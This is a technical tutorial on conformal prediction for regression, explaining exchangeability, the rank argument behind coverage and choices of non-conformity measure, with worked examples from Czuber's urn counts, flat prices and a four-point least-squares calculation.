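# Conformal prediction for regression: how a non-conformity measure and a plausibility function form a prediction region

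## Predicting a response with a region instead of a number

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that attaches a set of values to a prediction and guarantees how often such sets contain the true value. It works with any prediction rule, from a straight line to a neural network, and its only assumption about the data is a weak one, exchangeability. In regression, where the quantity to predict is a real number, the set is typically an interval around the predicted number.

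An analyst has n observations, each a pair z = (x, y) of features x and a response y. For example, x could be the floor area and age of a flat, and y the price for which it sold. The analyst wants to predict the unknown price yₙ₊₁ of a new flat with features xₙ₊₁. Hong and Nasreddine (2026), in *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction*, write the relation as Y = f(X) + ε, where f is an unknown function and ε is a random error. Ordinary regression estimates the conditional mean, here the average price of flats with those features, and so returns one number. If that number is 310,000, a buyer still cannot tell whether the sale price will be within 5,000 of it or within 100,000.

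Textbook error bounds depend on a model of the data, so they can fail if the model is wrong or if the analyst picked it after looking at the same data. Nonparametric models largely avoid both problems, but their predictions are usually valid only in the limit of large samples, as Hong and Nasreddine note.

### Regions, coverage and the mean

A prediction region is a set C of possible responses that the analyst computes from the n observations and the new features, before learning yₙ₊₁. Its coverage is the probability that C contains yₙ₊₁. A procedure has level 1−α if its coverage is at least 1−α, so α = 0.1 means coverage of at least 90%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024) call this probability marginal coverage because it averages over the randomness in both the n old observations and the new pair.

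The 90% therefore describes the procedure, not any particular interval it produces. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, explain the difference with bets. Before any data arrive, it is safe to offer 19 to 1 odds that a 95% region will contain the response. After seeing the data and the resulting region, the person who made the offer may want to withdraw it. Coverage also doesn't limit the region's size, since the whole real line always contains the response. A useful region must also be small, a property the literature calls efficiency.

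A prediction region is easy to confuse with a confidence interval for the mean, and a small data set shows how far apart the two can be. Around 1900 the students of Emanuel Czuber drew balls, with replacement, from an urn that held six balls numbered 1 to 6. After every hundred draws they wrote down how often ball 1 had come up. Shafer and Vovk reprint the first 19 counts. Sorted from smallest to largest, they are:

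10, 12, 12, 13, 14, 15, 15, 17, 17, 17, 17, 17, 18, 18, 19, 19, 20, 22, 22

The average is 16.53. If the counts are roughly normal, the standard 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from 14.9 to 18.1. Only nine of the 19 counts lie inside it, so it would be a poor bet for the twentieth. R. A. Fisher's 1935 formula for the next count gives about 9.4 to 23.7. (Shafer and Vovk print 9.55 to 23.51, which leaves out a factor of √(20/19).)

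With s for the sample standard deviation and t for the percentile of Student's distribution, the interval for the mean has half-width t·s/√n, and the interval for the next value has half-width t·s·√(1 + 1/n). As n grows, the interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width, but the interval for the next value does not, because individual values vary even when the mean is known precisely. Likewise, in regression, an interval for f(xₙ₊₁) can be very narrow while the response regularly falls outside it.

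### Exchangeability

Fisher's interval needs normal data. Conformal prediction drops that requirement and assumes only that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the random variables z₁, …, z_N have the same joint distribution in every order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable because their joint probability is a product, which does not depend on the order of its factors. Draws without replacement from a finite population are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. Data with a trend are not exchangeable. If prices rise every year, the latest sale is more likely than the others to be the highest, so the joint distribution depends on the order.

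Two coin tosses can show the difference between exchangeability and independence. Exchangeability requires only that heads-then-tails has the same probability as tails-then-heads. All three columns below, from Shafer and Vovk, meet this requirement.

| Outcome | A coin with 90% heads, tossed twice | A coin picked at random (90% heads or 90% tails), tossed twice | A pair of coins that tend to differ |
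|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| heads, tails | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| tails, heads | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| tails, tails | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.10 |

The tosses are independent only for the coin with 90% heads. When the coin is picked at random, heads on one toss makes it more likely that the coin favours heads, so the chance of heads on the other toss rises from 0.5 to 0.82. For the coins that tend to differ, heads on one toss lowers that chance from 0.5 to 0.2.

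That last distribution also cannot come from tossing an ordinary coin chosen at random. If the coin's chance of heads, p, is random, the probability of two heads is the average of p². This is at least the square of the average of p, which is 0.25 here, but the table gives two heads a probability of 0.10. Such cases occur only in finite sequences, because Bruno de Finetti, who studied exchangeability from 1929, proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent ones.

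Exchangeability can also be defined using a bag, which is a collection in which order does not count and repeats are allowed. In Shafer and Vovk's version, someone writes the N values on tiles, shakes them in a bag and hands the bag to a friend. The friend sees the values but not the order in which they arose. The variables are exchangeable exactly when, for the friend, every order of drawing out the tiles is equally likely. If the bag holds 3, 4, 4, 7 and 7, the probability that the last value was a 4 is 2/5.

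### The rank of the last number

Conformal prediction is based on a fact about ranks. If v₁, …, vₙ₊₁ are exchangeable real numbers and ties have probability zero, then the rank of vₙ₊₁, counted from the smallest, is equally likely to be any of 1, 2, …, n+1, each with probability 1/(n+1).

The proof takes a few lines. Fix a rank k, and for each position i consider the event that vᵢ has rank k.

1. Swap position i with position n+1. By exchangeability the joint distribution stays the same, so vᵢ has rank k with the same probability as vₙ₊₁.
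2. This holds for every i, so all n+1 events have one common probability.
3. Without ties, exactly one of the numbers has rank k. The n+1 events exclude each other and one of them must happen, so their probabilities sum to 1.
4. Each probability is therefore 1/(n+1).

The argument does not depend on the shape of the distribution or on a large n. The numbers could come from a normal distribution or from one with no finite mean.

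Ties can only raise the probability that fewer than k of the other numbers lie strictly below vᵢ. In any list of n+1 numbers, at least k positions satisfy this condition, and more than k may do so if values repeat. Every position again has the same probability of satisfying it, so that probability is at least k/(n+1). If all the numbers are equal, it is 1.

*A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) states the same result differently: the distribution of the rank dominates the uniform distribution. Breaking ties at random restores exact uniformity, and *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) does this by adding uniform noise.

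### Predicting from earlier values alone

Suppose for now that there are no features, only responses y₁, …, yₙ and a next one to predict. The rank fact concerns all n+1 values, and the analyst has only n of them, but this turns out not to matter. The new response is at or below the k-th smallest of the n earlier ones exactly when fewer than k of the earlier ones lie strictly below it. Without ties, that means its rank among all n+1 is at most k. So

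P(yₙ₊₁ ≤ k-th smallest of y₁, …, yₙ) = k/(n+1),

with "at least" in place of equality if ties can occur. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) reaches the same bound by putting an infinite value in the place of the unknown one. The reason this is safe, according to *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023), is that a quantile of the n+1 values is at its largest when the unseen value exceeds all the others.

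The denominator is n+1 rather than n, which matters in small samples. For an upper bound at level 1−α, the analyst uses the k-th smallest observed value, where k is (1−α)(n+1) rounded up. If k exceeds n, no observed value is high enough and the only valid bound is infinity. At 95%, the smallest workable sample is n = 19, where k = 0.95 × 20 = 19 and the bound is the largest observed value. With 18 values, the largest gives coverage of only 18/19, or 94.7%.

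Czuber's students supplied exactly 19 counts, the largest of them 22, so the procedure predicts that the twentieth count will be at most 22, with coverage of at least 95%. The new value falls below the smallest count, 10, with probability at most 1/20, and above the largest with probability at most 1/20, so the two-sided interval from 10 to 22 has level 90%. Fisher's formula at 90% gives about 10.6 to 22.4, so dropping the normal assumption changes the interval very little for these numbers. The twentieth count was 16. A two-sided 95% interval from the smallest value to the largest would require 39 observations, since 38/40 = 0.95.

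Hong and Nasreddine trace such intervals to Samuel Wilks in 1941 and to Fligner and Wolfe in 1976. Wilks's paper, "Determination of sample sizes for setting tolerance limits" (listed in Wilks's 1948 *Order statistics*), belongs to the literature on finding limits that hold a given share of a population. In *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, a 1952 report for the US National Bureau of Standards, Proschan explains why this problem coincides with predicting the next draw. Once the limits are set, the share of the population between them is the chance that the next independent draw lands between them. Limits that hold 90% of the population on average over repeated samples therefore also contain the next draw with probability 90%. Proschan credits the general theorem to a 1943 note by Paulson.

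### Why regression needs more

An analyst can use these intervals in a regression problem. If the pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) are exchangeable, so are the responses on their own, and the interval from the smallest response to the largest keeps its coverage. But this interval ignores the features, so it is the same for a studio flat as for a penthouse.

The natural repair is to apply the rank argument to errors instead of responses, but the coverage guarantee then relies on the new error being exchangeable with the old ones. The analyst fits a function f̂ to the n old points, computes the absolute residuals |yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ)|, takes the k-th smallest as a margin q, and reports f̂(xₙ₊₁) ± q. In general, the new error |yₙ₊₁ − f̂(xₙ₊₁)| is not exchangeable with the n residuals, because the analyst chose f̂ to lie close to the old points without using the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe the result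 as overfitting, in which the new error tends to be larger than the residuals and the margin comes out too small.

In an extreme case, a straight line fitted to two points with different x values passes through both, so both residuals are zero and the interval at the new point has zero width. If the errors have a continuous distribution, the new response misses the line with probability 1. Its absolute residual is then always the largest of the three, which would happen only one time in three if the residuals were exchangeable. A model flexible enough to pass through all n points fails in the same way at any sample size.

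Fits that follow the data less closely have the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose f̂ is the average of n independent responses with variance σ². Each old response pulls the average toward itself, so its deviation from the average has variance σ²(1 − 1/n). The new response has no such effect, so its deviation has variance σ²(1 + 1/n). For n = 5, these variances are 0.8σ² and 1.2σ². The difference shrinks as n grows, but a guarantee for finite samples can't rely on n being large.

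The swap step in the proof fails because exchanging an old pair with the new one changes the data used to fit f̂. This changes the errors instead of only reordering them.

An analyst can restore the symmetry by fitting f̂ on one part of the data and taking residuals only on the rest, so that the fit uses neither the held-out points nor the new one. This is split conformal prediction, and it leaves a smaller sample for each task. Full conformal prediction instead includes the new point in the fit. Since the new point's response is unknown, the analyst tries candidate values one at a time. Each candidate joins the data, and a non-conformity measure (a fixed function of how badly an observation fits a bag of others) scores all n+1 observations. The candidate stays in the region unless its score is among the most extreme. The core of the coverage theorem is that when the candidate equals the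 true response, the n+1 scores are exchangeable, so the true response's score is unlikely to be among the most extreme.

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. Gammerman, Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik published an early version in 1998, and Craig Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk introduced the rank-based form in 1999. Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues described the split variant in 2002. The first book on the subject, *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (2005), by Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer, set out the mathematical framework.

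## What a non-conformity measure is and how to choose one

Full conformal prediction ranks n+1 scores produced by a non-conformity measure M(B, z), which the analyst must supply. This function takes a bag B of observations and a single observation z and returns a real number. A larger number means that z fits B worse. The number doesn't need to have a unit or a probabilistic meaning, and it may be negative.

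Five flats with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 rooms sold for 17, 19, 31, 33 and 35, in tens of thousands. A sixth flat has three rooms and an unknown price. The least-squares line fitted to the five sales is 12 + 5x, where x is the number of rooms, so it predicts 27 for the sixth flat. Suppose M(B, z) is the distance between the price in z and the price predicted by the least-squares line fitted to B. If B is the bag of five sales, a candidate price of 28 for the sixth flat has M = 1, and a candidate price of 35 has M = 8.

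### Indifference to the order of the bag

The definition requires only that M(B, z) not depend on the order of the observations in B. Papadopoulos (2023), in *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression*, meets this requirement by defining M on multisets, also called bags.

The rank argument swaps an old observation with the new one and requires their scores to swap too, without changing in value. A measure that depends on the order of the observations can violate this requirement. For example, a measure could give the last observation a score of 1 and all the others 0. The new observation always comes last, so it always has the highest score, and the prediction region is empty at any α of at least 1/(n+1).

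Violations in practice are harder to spot. A neural network that processes its training data in sequence can end up with different weights if the order changes. Shafer and Vovk mention implementations of support-vector machines, a classification method, that have the same flaw. Their remedy is to shuffle the data first.

### Choosing the measure before seeing the region

An analyst who computes regions with several measures and reports the shortest one loses the coverage guarantee. With two measures at level 90%, each region misses the response with probability at most 10%. The reported region could miss whenever either one does, so its miss rate can be as high as 20%.

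The analyst can still tune the measure if the tuning rule is also symmetric. Suppose several measures differ only in a setting, such as the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour prediction, and the analyst chooses the setting by applying a rule to the bag that contains both B and z. The rule and the measure together are still a function of a bag and an observation, so they form a non-conformity measure. In full conformal prediction, the analyst must then repeat the selection for every candidate value, with that candidate included in the data.

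Split conformal prediction is more permissive. Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) note in *Conformalized Quantile Regression* that the fitting algorithm need not treat its training observations symmetrically. The analyst can tune freely on those observations because the non-conformity measure M is fixed before the held-out observations are used.

### Only the order of the scores matters

The plausibility of a candidate is the share of the n+1 scores that are at least as large as its own. Any strictly increasing transformation of M preserves these comparisons, so it leaves the region unchanged. For example, the absolute residuals of the five flats from their line are 0, 3, 4, 1 and 2. Squaring them gives 0, 9, 16, 1 and 4, which ranks the flats in the same order. Shafer and Vovk conclude that the choice of distance is unimportant compared with the choice of point predictor.

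This invariance requires a transformation that preserves the order of the scores and is the same for every observation. Squaring signed residuals can reverse their order, since −3 is below 2 but 9 is above 4. Dividing each flat's absolute residual by its number of rooms gives 0, 1.5, 1.33, 0.25 and 0.4, so the two-room flat replaces the three-room flat as the worst fit. Including the scored observation in the fit, rather than leaving it out, can also change the ranking.

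Transforming the response before fitting changes the prediction region, because it can change which errors are larger. A response of 13 against a prediction of 10 differs by 3, and a response of 44 against a prediction of 40 differs by 4, but on a logarithmic scale the first error is larger.

### What the definition permits

M only has to be symmetric, so even very poor measures qualify. Papadopoulos, Vovk and Gammerman (2014), in *Regression Conformal Prediction with Nearest Neighbours*, consider a measure that always returns the same value. Every candidate then has plausibility 1, so the region is the whole real line, which is valid but useless.

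A measure that depends only on x is just as useless. If M is the distance of x from the average x in the bag, the candidate's score is the same for every y. The region is then empty if the new x is among the most extreme, and the whole line otherwise. Empty regions occur with probability at most α, so the procedure keeps its coverage.

A measure that ignores x can give finite regions, but it wastes the information in x. If M is the distance from the average price, the prices of the five flats deviate from their mean of 27 by 10, 8, 4, 6 and 8, while they deviate from the line by at most 4.

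The signed residual y − f̂(x), where f̂ is a regression function fitted to B, gives high scores only to responses far above the fit, so the region has an upper limit but no lower one. Reversing the sign gives a lower limit instead. In the simplest case, M(B, y) = y, there are no features and no fit, and a candidate stays in the region if enough observed values are at least as large. For the 19 counts by Czuber's students, this measure reproduces the 95% upper bound of 22.

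### Residuals from a mean or a median

The usual starting point in regression is the absolute residual from an estimated conditional mean:

M(B, (x, y)) = |y − f̂(x)|.

Coverage does not require f̂ to be accurate, but the size of the region depends on its accuracy. In split conformal prediction, the candidates with scores up to a cutoff c form the interval f̂(x) ± c, which has the same width at every x. Romano and colleagues cite a finding by Jing Lei and others that widths in full conformal prediction also vary little with x if the fit is reasonably stable. The measure therefore suits errors that are roughly symmetric and equally spread at all x. If studio prices are easier to predict than penthouse prices, the interval is too wide for studios and too narrow for penthouses.

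Replacing the mean with an estimated conditional median m̂(x) gives |y − m̂(x)|. This measure relies on the same assumption about the spread, but a few extreme responses affect the prediction less. Among the five flats, the three closest in size to the sixth sold for 19, 31 and 33, with mean 27.7 and median 31. If a clerk mistypes 19 as 190, the mean rises to 84.7 but the median only to 33.

### Residuals divided by an estimated spread

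To let the width vary, the analyst can divide each residual by an estimate σ̂(x) of the typical error at x:

M(B, (x, y)) = |y − f̂(x)| / σ̂(x).

Papadopoulos and colleagues give the reason for dividing the absolute residual by σ̂(x), an estimate of the scale of the errors at x. If two observations have the same absolute residual, the one that was easier to predict is stranger. In split conformal prediction, a cutoff c on this measure gives the interval f̂(x) ± c·σ̂(x). The measure works best if the errors differ across x only in scale and there are enough data to estimate that scale.

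*A Review of Nonconformity Measures for Conformal Prediction in Regression* (Kato, Tax and Loog, 2023) describes a common way to obtain σ̂. The analyst fits f̂, then fits a second model to predict the logarithm of f̂'s absolute residuals from x. Exponentiating the second model's prediction gives σ̂ and keeps it positive. Other estimates use the average error among neighbouring observations or the disagreement between models in an ensemble.

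Dividing by a very small σ̂(x) can turn an ordinary residual into a very large score, so many versions divide by σ̂(x) + β, where β ≥ 0 is a constant. As β grows, the relative differences between the denominators shrink, and the order of the scores approaches that of the absolute residuals. The review also reports an objection by Lei and colleagues that if the true spread is constant, estimating it only adds noise to the scores and makes the regions less efficient.

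According to Papadopoulos, normalised measures have become standard in split conformal prediction. They are much rarer in full conformal prediction, because σ̂ may change with each candidate value. Papadopoulos's method, which takes the spread from a Gaussian process model, was only the second full conformal method for regression to use a normalised measure.

### Six nearest-neighbour measures

Papadopoulos and colleagues proposed the first such method, which predicts y with a weighted average ŷ of the responses of the k nearest observations. They use two measures of how hard an observation is to predict. The first, λ, is the sum of distances from x to its k nearest neighbours, divided by the median of this sum over the training data. It is large when the prediction relies on distant observations. The second, ξ, is the standard deviation of the neighbours' responses, divided by its median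 over the training data. It is large when the neighbours' responses vary widely.

All six measures divide |y − ŷ| by a function of these quantities:

- by γ + λ or exp(γλ), which use distance alone
- by γ + ξ or exp(γξ), which use disagreement alone
- by γ + λ + ξ or exp(γλ) + exp(ρξ), which use both

The constants γ and ρ control how strongly the width depends on difficulty. Raising γ weakens this dependence in the sums and strengthens it in the exponentials. The measures rely on difficulty showing up in the local geometry of the data. This is only partly true of ξ, because neighbours' responses also differ where f is steep, even without noise.

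All six measures work in split conformal prediction, but the authors could use only the two distance measures in the full version. In the full version, the candidate may be one of an observation's neighbours, so ξ changes with y. The scores from the other four measures then no longer have the form |a + by|, which the authors' algorithm requires. Those four still satisfy the definition of a non-conformity measure, so the obstacle is computational.

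### Distance outside a pair of quantiles

Conformalized quantile regression, the method of Romano and colleagues, starts from estimates L(x) and U(x) of a lower and an upper quantile of the response at x, such as the 5% and 95% quantiles, rather than from a central prediction. Quantile regression obtains these estimates with a loss function that weights errors above and below the fit differently. For the 95% quantile, the loss is 0.95 for each unit by which a response exceeds the fit and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. Raising the fit slightly reduces the loss at a rate of 0.95 for each response above the fit and increases it at a rate of 0.05 for each response below, so the two effects balance when about 95% of responses lie below the fit.

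The range from L(x) to U(x) adapts to uneven and asymmetric spread, but in finite samples it may contain far fewer than 90% of new responses. The measure corrects for this:

M(B, (x, y)) = max{L(x) − y, y − U(x)}.

The score is the distance from the candidate to the nearer end of the range from L(x) to U(x), with a minus sign if the candidate is inside the range. If L = 20 and U = 34 for the sixth flat, a candidate of 36 scores 2 and a candidate of 31 scores −3. A cutoff c gives the interval from L(x) − c to U(x) + c. The cutoff is positive and widens the interval if the estimated quantiles were too close together, or negative and narrows it if they were too far apart.

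The correction c is the same at every x, so only L and U adapt the region to x. Poor quantile estimates widen the regions but don't reduce the coverage. Because the formula takes a maximum, all the misses can fall on one side. Romano and colleagues therefore offer a variant that scores L(x) − y and y − U(x) separately and chooses a cutoff for each, which controls the miss rate in each tail.

"Conformalized Quantile Regression" compares three measures on simulated data whose spread varies strongly with x and which contain a few extreme outliers. With random forests and a target coverage of 90%, the average interval length was 2.91 for absolute residuals, 2.86 for normalised residuals and 1.99 for the quantile measure. Coverage was between 91% and 92% for all three. The example was designed to favour the quantile measure, but the paper also reports shorter intervals than competing methods across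 eleven real data sets.

Kivaranovic and colleagues proposed a similar quantile-based method at about the same time. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, proved that both methods are asymptotically efficient under additional assumptions. The version by Romano and colleagues typically gave tighter intervals in finite samples.

### An estimated density

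An analyst who can estimate the whole conditional density p̂(y | x) can use its negative, −p̂(y | x), as a non-conformity measure. Many authors use the density itself and call it a conformity measure, since larger values mean a better fit.

Among all sets that contain the response at x with a given probability, the shortest consists of the points where the true density is highest. In any other set, replacing a stretch of low density with an equally long stretch of higher density would increase the probability. If the density has two peaks, the shortest set may consist of two separate intervals.

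For normal errors, the logarithm turns this measure into something familiar:

−log p(y | x) = log σ(x) + (y − f(x))² / (2σ(x)²) + constant.

If σ is the same everywhere, these scores have the same order as the absolute residuals, so both scores give the same regions. If σ varies, log σ(x) is added to a squared normalised residual, which raises the scores where the noise is large. A single cutoff for all x then covers noisy cases less often, which is partly how it keeps the average length low.

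Eck and Crawford (2019), in *Efficient and minimal length parametric conformal prediction regions*, compare scores either only within bins of the feature space or after transforming all responses to a common distribution. They estimate the density by maximum likelihood from the augmented data. The regions keep their finite-sample coverage even if the model is wrong, and their length approaches the minimum if the model is right. With one or two features, the excess length shrinks at the rate √(log n / n). With d > 2 features, the rate for the binned version slows to (log n / n)^(1/d) because the bins have to cover more dimensions.

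Other measures aim at the shape of the region, including the polynomial measure of Hong and Nasreddine.

### Early comparisons

Shafer and Vovk's 2008 tutorial compares two non-conformity measures on a small regression example. They drew 25 irises at random from 100 that Edgar Anderson had measured, and predicted the petal width of the last one, which was actually 1.4, from its sepal length of 6.8. One measure was the distance from the median petal width of the nearest neighbours, and the other was the absolute residual from a least-squares line. They also computed the textbook interval, which assumes normal errors, for comparison.

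| Level | Textbook interval | Nearest neighbour | Least-squares line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 1.0 to 2.3 | 0.9 to 2.2 | 1.0 to 2.4 |
| 92% | 1.1 to 2.2 | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.3 |

The nearest-neighbour interval shrinks sharply from the 96% level to the 92% level because of a single flower. That flower's score of 0.70 sets the cutoff at 96%, and the next score, 0.40, sets it at 92%. (Shafer and Vovk print the 96% interval as 0.8 to 2.3, based on a largest score of 0.75, but their data give 0.70.) A sample of 25 is too small to rank the measures, though it can illustrate the method.

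Papadopoulos and colleagues ran much larger nearest-neighbour experiments, first published in 2011. They used six data sets of 506 to 8,192 observations, ran cross-validation ten times on each, and set γ and ρ to 0.5 throughout. The table gives median widths at the 95% level. The "combined" measure divides by exp(γλ) + exp(ρξ), and the "distance" measure divides by exp(γλ).

| Data set | Split, absolute residual | Split, combined | Full, absolute residual | Full, distance |
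|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 19.4 | 13.9 | 17.8 | 14.5 |
| Abalone age | 9.49 | 7.96 | 9.27 | 8.28 |
| Computer activity | 13.6 | 11.1 | 13.2 | 10.9 |
| Robot arm, position | 0.508 | 0.487 | 0.491 | 0.481 |
| Bank queues | 0.209 | 0.143 | 0.201 | 0.173 |
| Robot arm, acceleration | 10.0 | 9.24 | 9.69 | 9.46 |

In the split version, the combined measure shortened the median interval by between 4% and 32%. Miss rates stayed between 4.5% and 5.5% for every measure and data set, as the theory predicts. (The authors chose k partly on data that they later used for scoring, which breaks strict symmetry, but these rates show no visible harm.)

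At the 99% level, however, dividing the absolute residual by γ + ξ gave wider median intervals than using the residual alone on both robot-arm data sets. Medians also do not show how wide the widest intervals are, and the measures based on disagreement produced a much larger range of widths than those based on distance.

Normalised measures lost their advantage on artificial data from a Gaussian process with constant noise. At the 95% level, median widths were between 3.98 and 4.02 for all the measures, against 3.94 for a model that used the true process. Ignoring the features entirely also gives a width of 3.94, because the 1,000 training points were scattered so thinly over five dimensions that they carried almost no information about each other. Every test point was equally hard to predict, so a normalised measure had no differences in difficulty to adjust for.

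### Small samples and combinations of measures

Kato and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2023 and found too few direct comparisons to say which measure was more efficient. In *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity*, Kato, Tax and Loog (2024) then compared absolute residuals, normalised residuals and the quantile measure in split conformal prediction with 100 to 1,000 observations. They used neural networks, Gaussian processes and quantile regression by gradient boosting, all without extensive tuning. The simulated data had constant, varying or skewed noise and up to eight features, and the real data came from three engineering data sets. They repeated each experiment 100 times.

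No measure was consistently the most efficient, and more data did not always give shorter intervals. The normalised measure with a neural network sometimes became abruptly less efficient, especially in the smaller samples. These drops are consistent with the objection that estimating a second function adds noise.

The comparison of interval lengths may slightly favour the absolute and normalised measures at the smallest sample sizes. With 100 observations, only 20 remain for calibration. At the 90% level, the printed formula for these two measures selects the 18th smallest of the 20 scores, which gives coverage of 18/21, or 86%. The formula for the quantile measure includes the usual correction and selects the 19th, which gives 90%. If the code follows the printed formulas, the missing correction made the absolute and normalised intervals slightly shorter.

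In a more recent approach, each model uses the measure that suits it. *Conformalized Super Learner* (Wu, Leisen and colleagues, 2026) builds on the Super Learner, an established method that combines prediction models with weights based on their cross-validated errors. Each model produces its own conformal region. Most use absolute residuals, but a model that also estimates the spread uses quantile residuals, which are the same as normalised residuals when the errors are normal. A candidate value is in the final region if the models whose regions contain it have more than half of the total weight.

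In the split version, the vote weakens the coverage guarantee from 1−α to 1−2α, so combining 90% regions ensures only 80% coverage. If a single model holds more than half the weight, the final region is that model's region, and the guarantee remains 1−α. In the full version, these guarantees hold only in the limit of large samples.

In simulations with 1,000 repetitions per setting, coverage stayed between 90% and 92%. With uneven noise and 100 observations, the split version had an average width of 6.49, compared with 6.20 for the correctly specified model alone. The full version had an average width of 5.17, so using all the data for fitting reduced the width more here than knowing the right model and its measure did.

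Wu and colleagues also predicted creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, for 5,027 participants in a US health survey. The full version covered 91.4% of test cases with a mean width of 0.528, while standard linear-regression intervals covered 91.6% with a mean width of 0.556. A random forest with absolute residuals held 57% of the weight, so the vote gave the forest's region, and the 5% reduction in width can't be credited to mixing measures. The models predicted the logarithm of creatinine, which makes the intervals for creatinine itself wider at higher predicted levels, even with a plain absolute residual.

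### No measure is best for all data

A theorem by Shafer and Vovk explains why we can limit the search to conformal prediction. Suppose another method does not depend on the order of the old observations, has coverage of at least 1−α for all exchangeable data, and gives larger regions at higher confidence levels. Then some non-conformity measure produces regions that lie inside that method's regions.

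The measure scores z by the highest confidence level at which the rival's prediction region, computed from B, excludes z. At confidence level 1 − α, when the rival predicts each observation in a bag of n+1 from the others, it can exclude at most a share α of them. Otherwise, its error rate would exceed α when the bag is randomly ordered. If the conformal region includes a candidate, more than a share α of the observations have scores at least as high as the candidate's. If the rival excluded that candidate, it would also exclude all of these observations, which would exceed the limit. The rival's region therefore includes every candidate in the conformal region.

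The density argument shows that no non-conformity measure is best for every distribution, because the shortest region depends on the true distribution of the response, which the analyst does not know. The absolute residual ranks candidates badly when the noise level varies, but when the noise is constant and symmetric, it already ranks them in the best order, and estimating a spread can only add error.

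In the experiments, normalised and quantile measures gave large gains where the spread varied and there was enough data to estimate it. Elsewhere they gave small gains or did worse. The absolute residual is a sensible default for a small sample with no sign of uneven spread. With more data and clearly uneven spread, the quantile measure has strong supporting results, and the analyst can compare it with a normalised residual on the data reserved for fitting.

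## Scoring each observation against the augmented data

A non-conformity score means little without other scores to compare it with, so the analyst has to score the old observations by the same rule. A candidate price 8 above the fitted line may be implausible or ordinary, depending on how far the other prices lie from lines fitted in the same way.

### Leaving out one observation at a time

Hong and Nasreddine write the procedure as a short algorithm. Its inputs are the n observations, the new features xₙ₊₁, a non-conformity measure M and one candidate value y.

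1. Pair the candidate with the new features to form zₙ₊₁ = (xₙ₊₁, y), and add this pair to the n observations. The augmented data now contain n+1 observations.
2. Remove z₁, and use M to score it against the n observations that remain. Call the score μ₁.
3. Put z₁ back, remove z₂ and score it in the same way. Continue until every observation, including zₙ₊₁, has a score.
4. Count the scores that are at least as large as μₙ₊₁, and divide by n+1.

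The result of step 4 is the plausibility of y. A different candidate changes the augmented data, so the analyst has to start again from step 1.

If M is the absolute residual, each score requires a fit. For regression, Cella and Martin (2022), in *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems*, fit a mean function to the other n observations and take the distance from yᵢ to the fitted value at xᵢ. *Building Conformal Prediction Intervals with Approximate Message Passing* (2024) describes the same computation as n+1 leave-one-out fits for every candidate. Hong and Nasreddine leave zᵢ out of its own bag because a model tends to fit an observation too well if it was used in the fit. The same reason applies in leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard way of estimating prediction error.

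The analyst scores each of the n + 1 observations, including the candidate, by comparing it with the other n. When the analyst scores an old observation, the fit includes the candidate, so an extreme candidate can pull the fit away from the old observations and raise their scores. When the analyst scores the candidate, the fit uses only the n old observations, so the score is |y − f̂(xₙ₊₁)|, the distance from the ordinary prediction.

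### An example with four observations

Four observations are enough to do the whole calculation by hand. They are (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 3) and (2, 5), and the new observation has x = 3. The model is a line through the origin, y = bx, fitted by least squares, which gives the slope

b = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ².

For the four observations, Σxᵢyᵢ = 1 + 3 + 6 + 10 = 20 and Σxᵢ² = 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10, so the slope is 2 and the prediction at x = 3 is 6. We write the candidate as y = 6 + d, where d is its signed distance from the prediction.

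Adding (3, 6 + d) raises Σxᵢ² to 19 and Σxᵢyᵢ to 38 + 3d. To score (1, 1), the analyst removes it again, which leaves 18 and 37 + 3d. The slope without (1, 1) is (37 + 3d)/18, and the residual is

1 − (37 + 3d)/18 = −(19 + 3d)/18.

For (2, 3), the remaining sums are 15 and 32 + 3d. The line predicts 2(32 + 3d)/15 at x = 2, so the residual is −(19 + 6d)/15. The other two old observations work the same way. Removing the candidate restores the original line with slope 2, so the candidate's own residual is d.

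| Observation removed | Slope of the line through the rest | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (37 + 3d)/18 | \|19 + 3d\|/18 |
| (1, 3) | (35 + 3d)/18 | \|19 − 3d\|/18 |
| (2, 3) | (32 + 3d)/15 | \|19 + 6d\|/15 |
| (2, 5) | (28 + 3d)/15 | \|19 − 6d\|/15 |
| (3, 6 + d) | 2 | \|d\| |

These scores are deleted residuals, since each one comes from a fit that leaves out the observation being scored. At d = 0 the candidate lies on the line and scores 0, while the old observations score 1.06 or 1.27. As d grows, the candidate pulls the line upwards, so the scores rise for (1, 1) and (2, 3), which lie below the line, and fall at first for (1, 3) and (2, 5).

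### Residuals from a single fit

The analyst could instead fit one line to all five observations and use its residuals. The slope is then (38 + 3d)/19, or 2 + 3d/19, and the absolute residuals are

|19 + 3d|, |19 − 3d|, |19 + 6d|, |19 − 6d| and |10d|, each divided by 19.

These are included residuals. For the old observations, they differ from the deleted residuals only in their denominators. The candidate's score falls from |d| to 10|d|/19, because including the candidate in the fit moves the line towards it and removes almost half of its error.

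Inclusion is simpler to compute. For a model with no algebraic shortcut, it requires one fit per candidate, while deletion requires n+1. Burnaev and Vovk (2014), in *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression*, chose included residuals because they made the analysis feasible, and mentioned deleted residuals as an alternative. But inclusion is a poor choice for a model flexible enough to pass through every point, because all n+1 residuals are then zero for every candidate and the region is the whole real line. Deletion avoids this problem by predicting each observation from a model fitted to the others.

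### How leverage connects the two residuals

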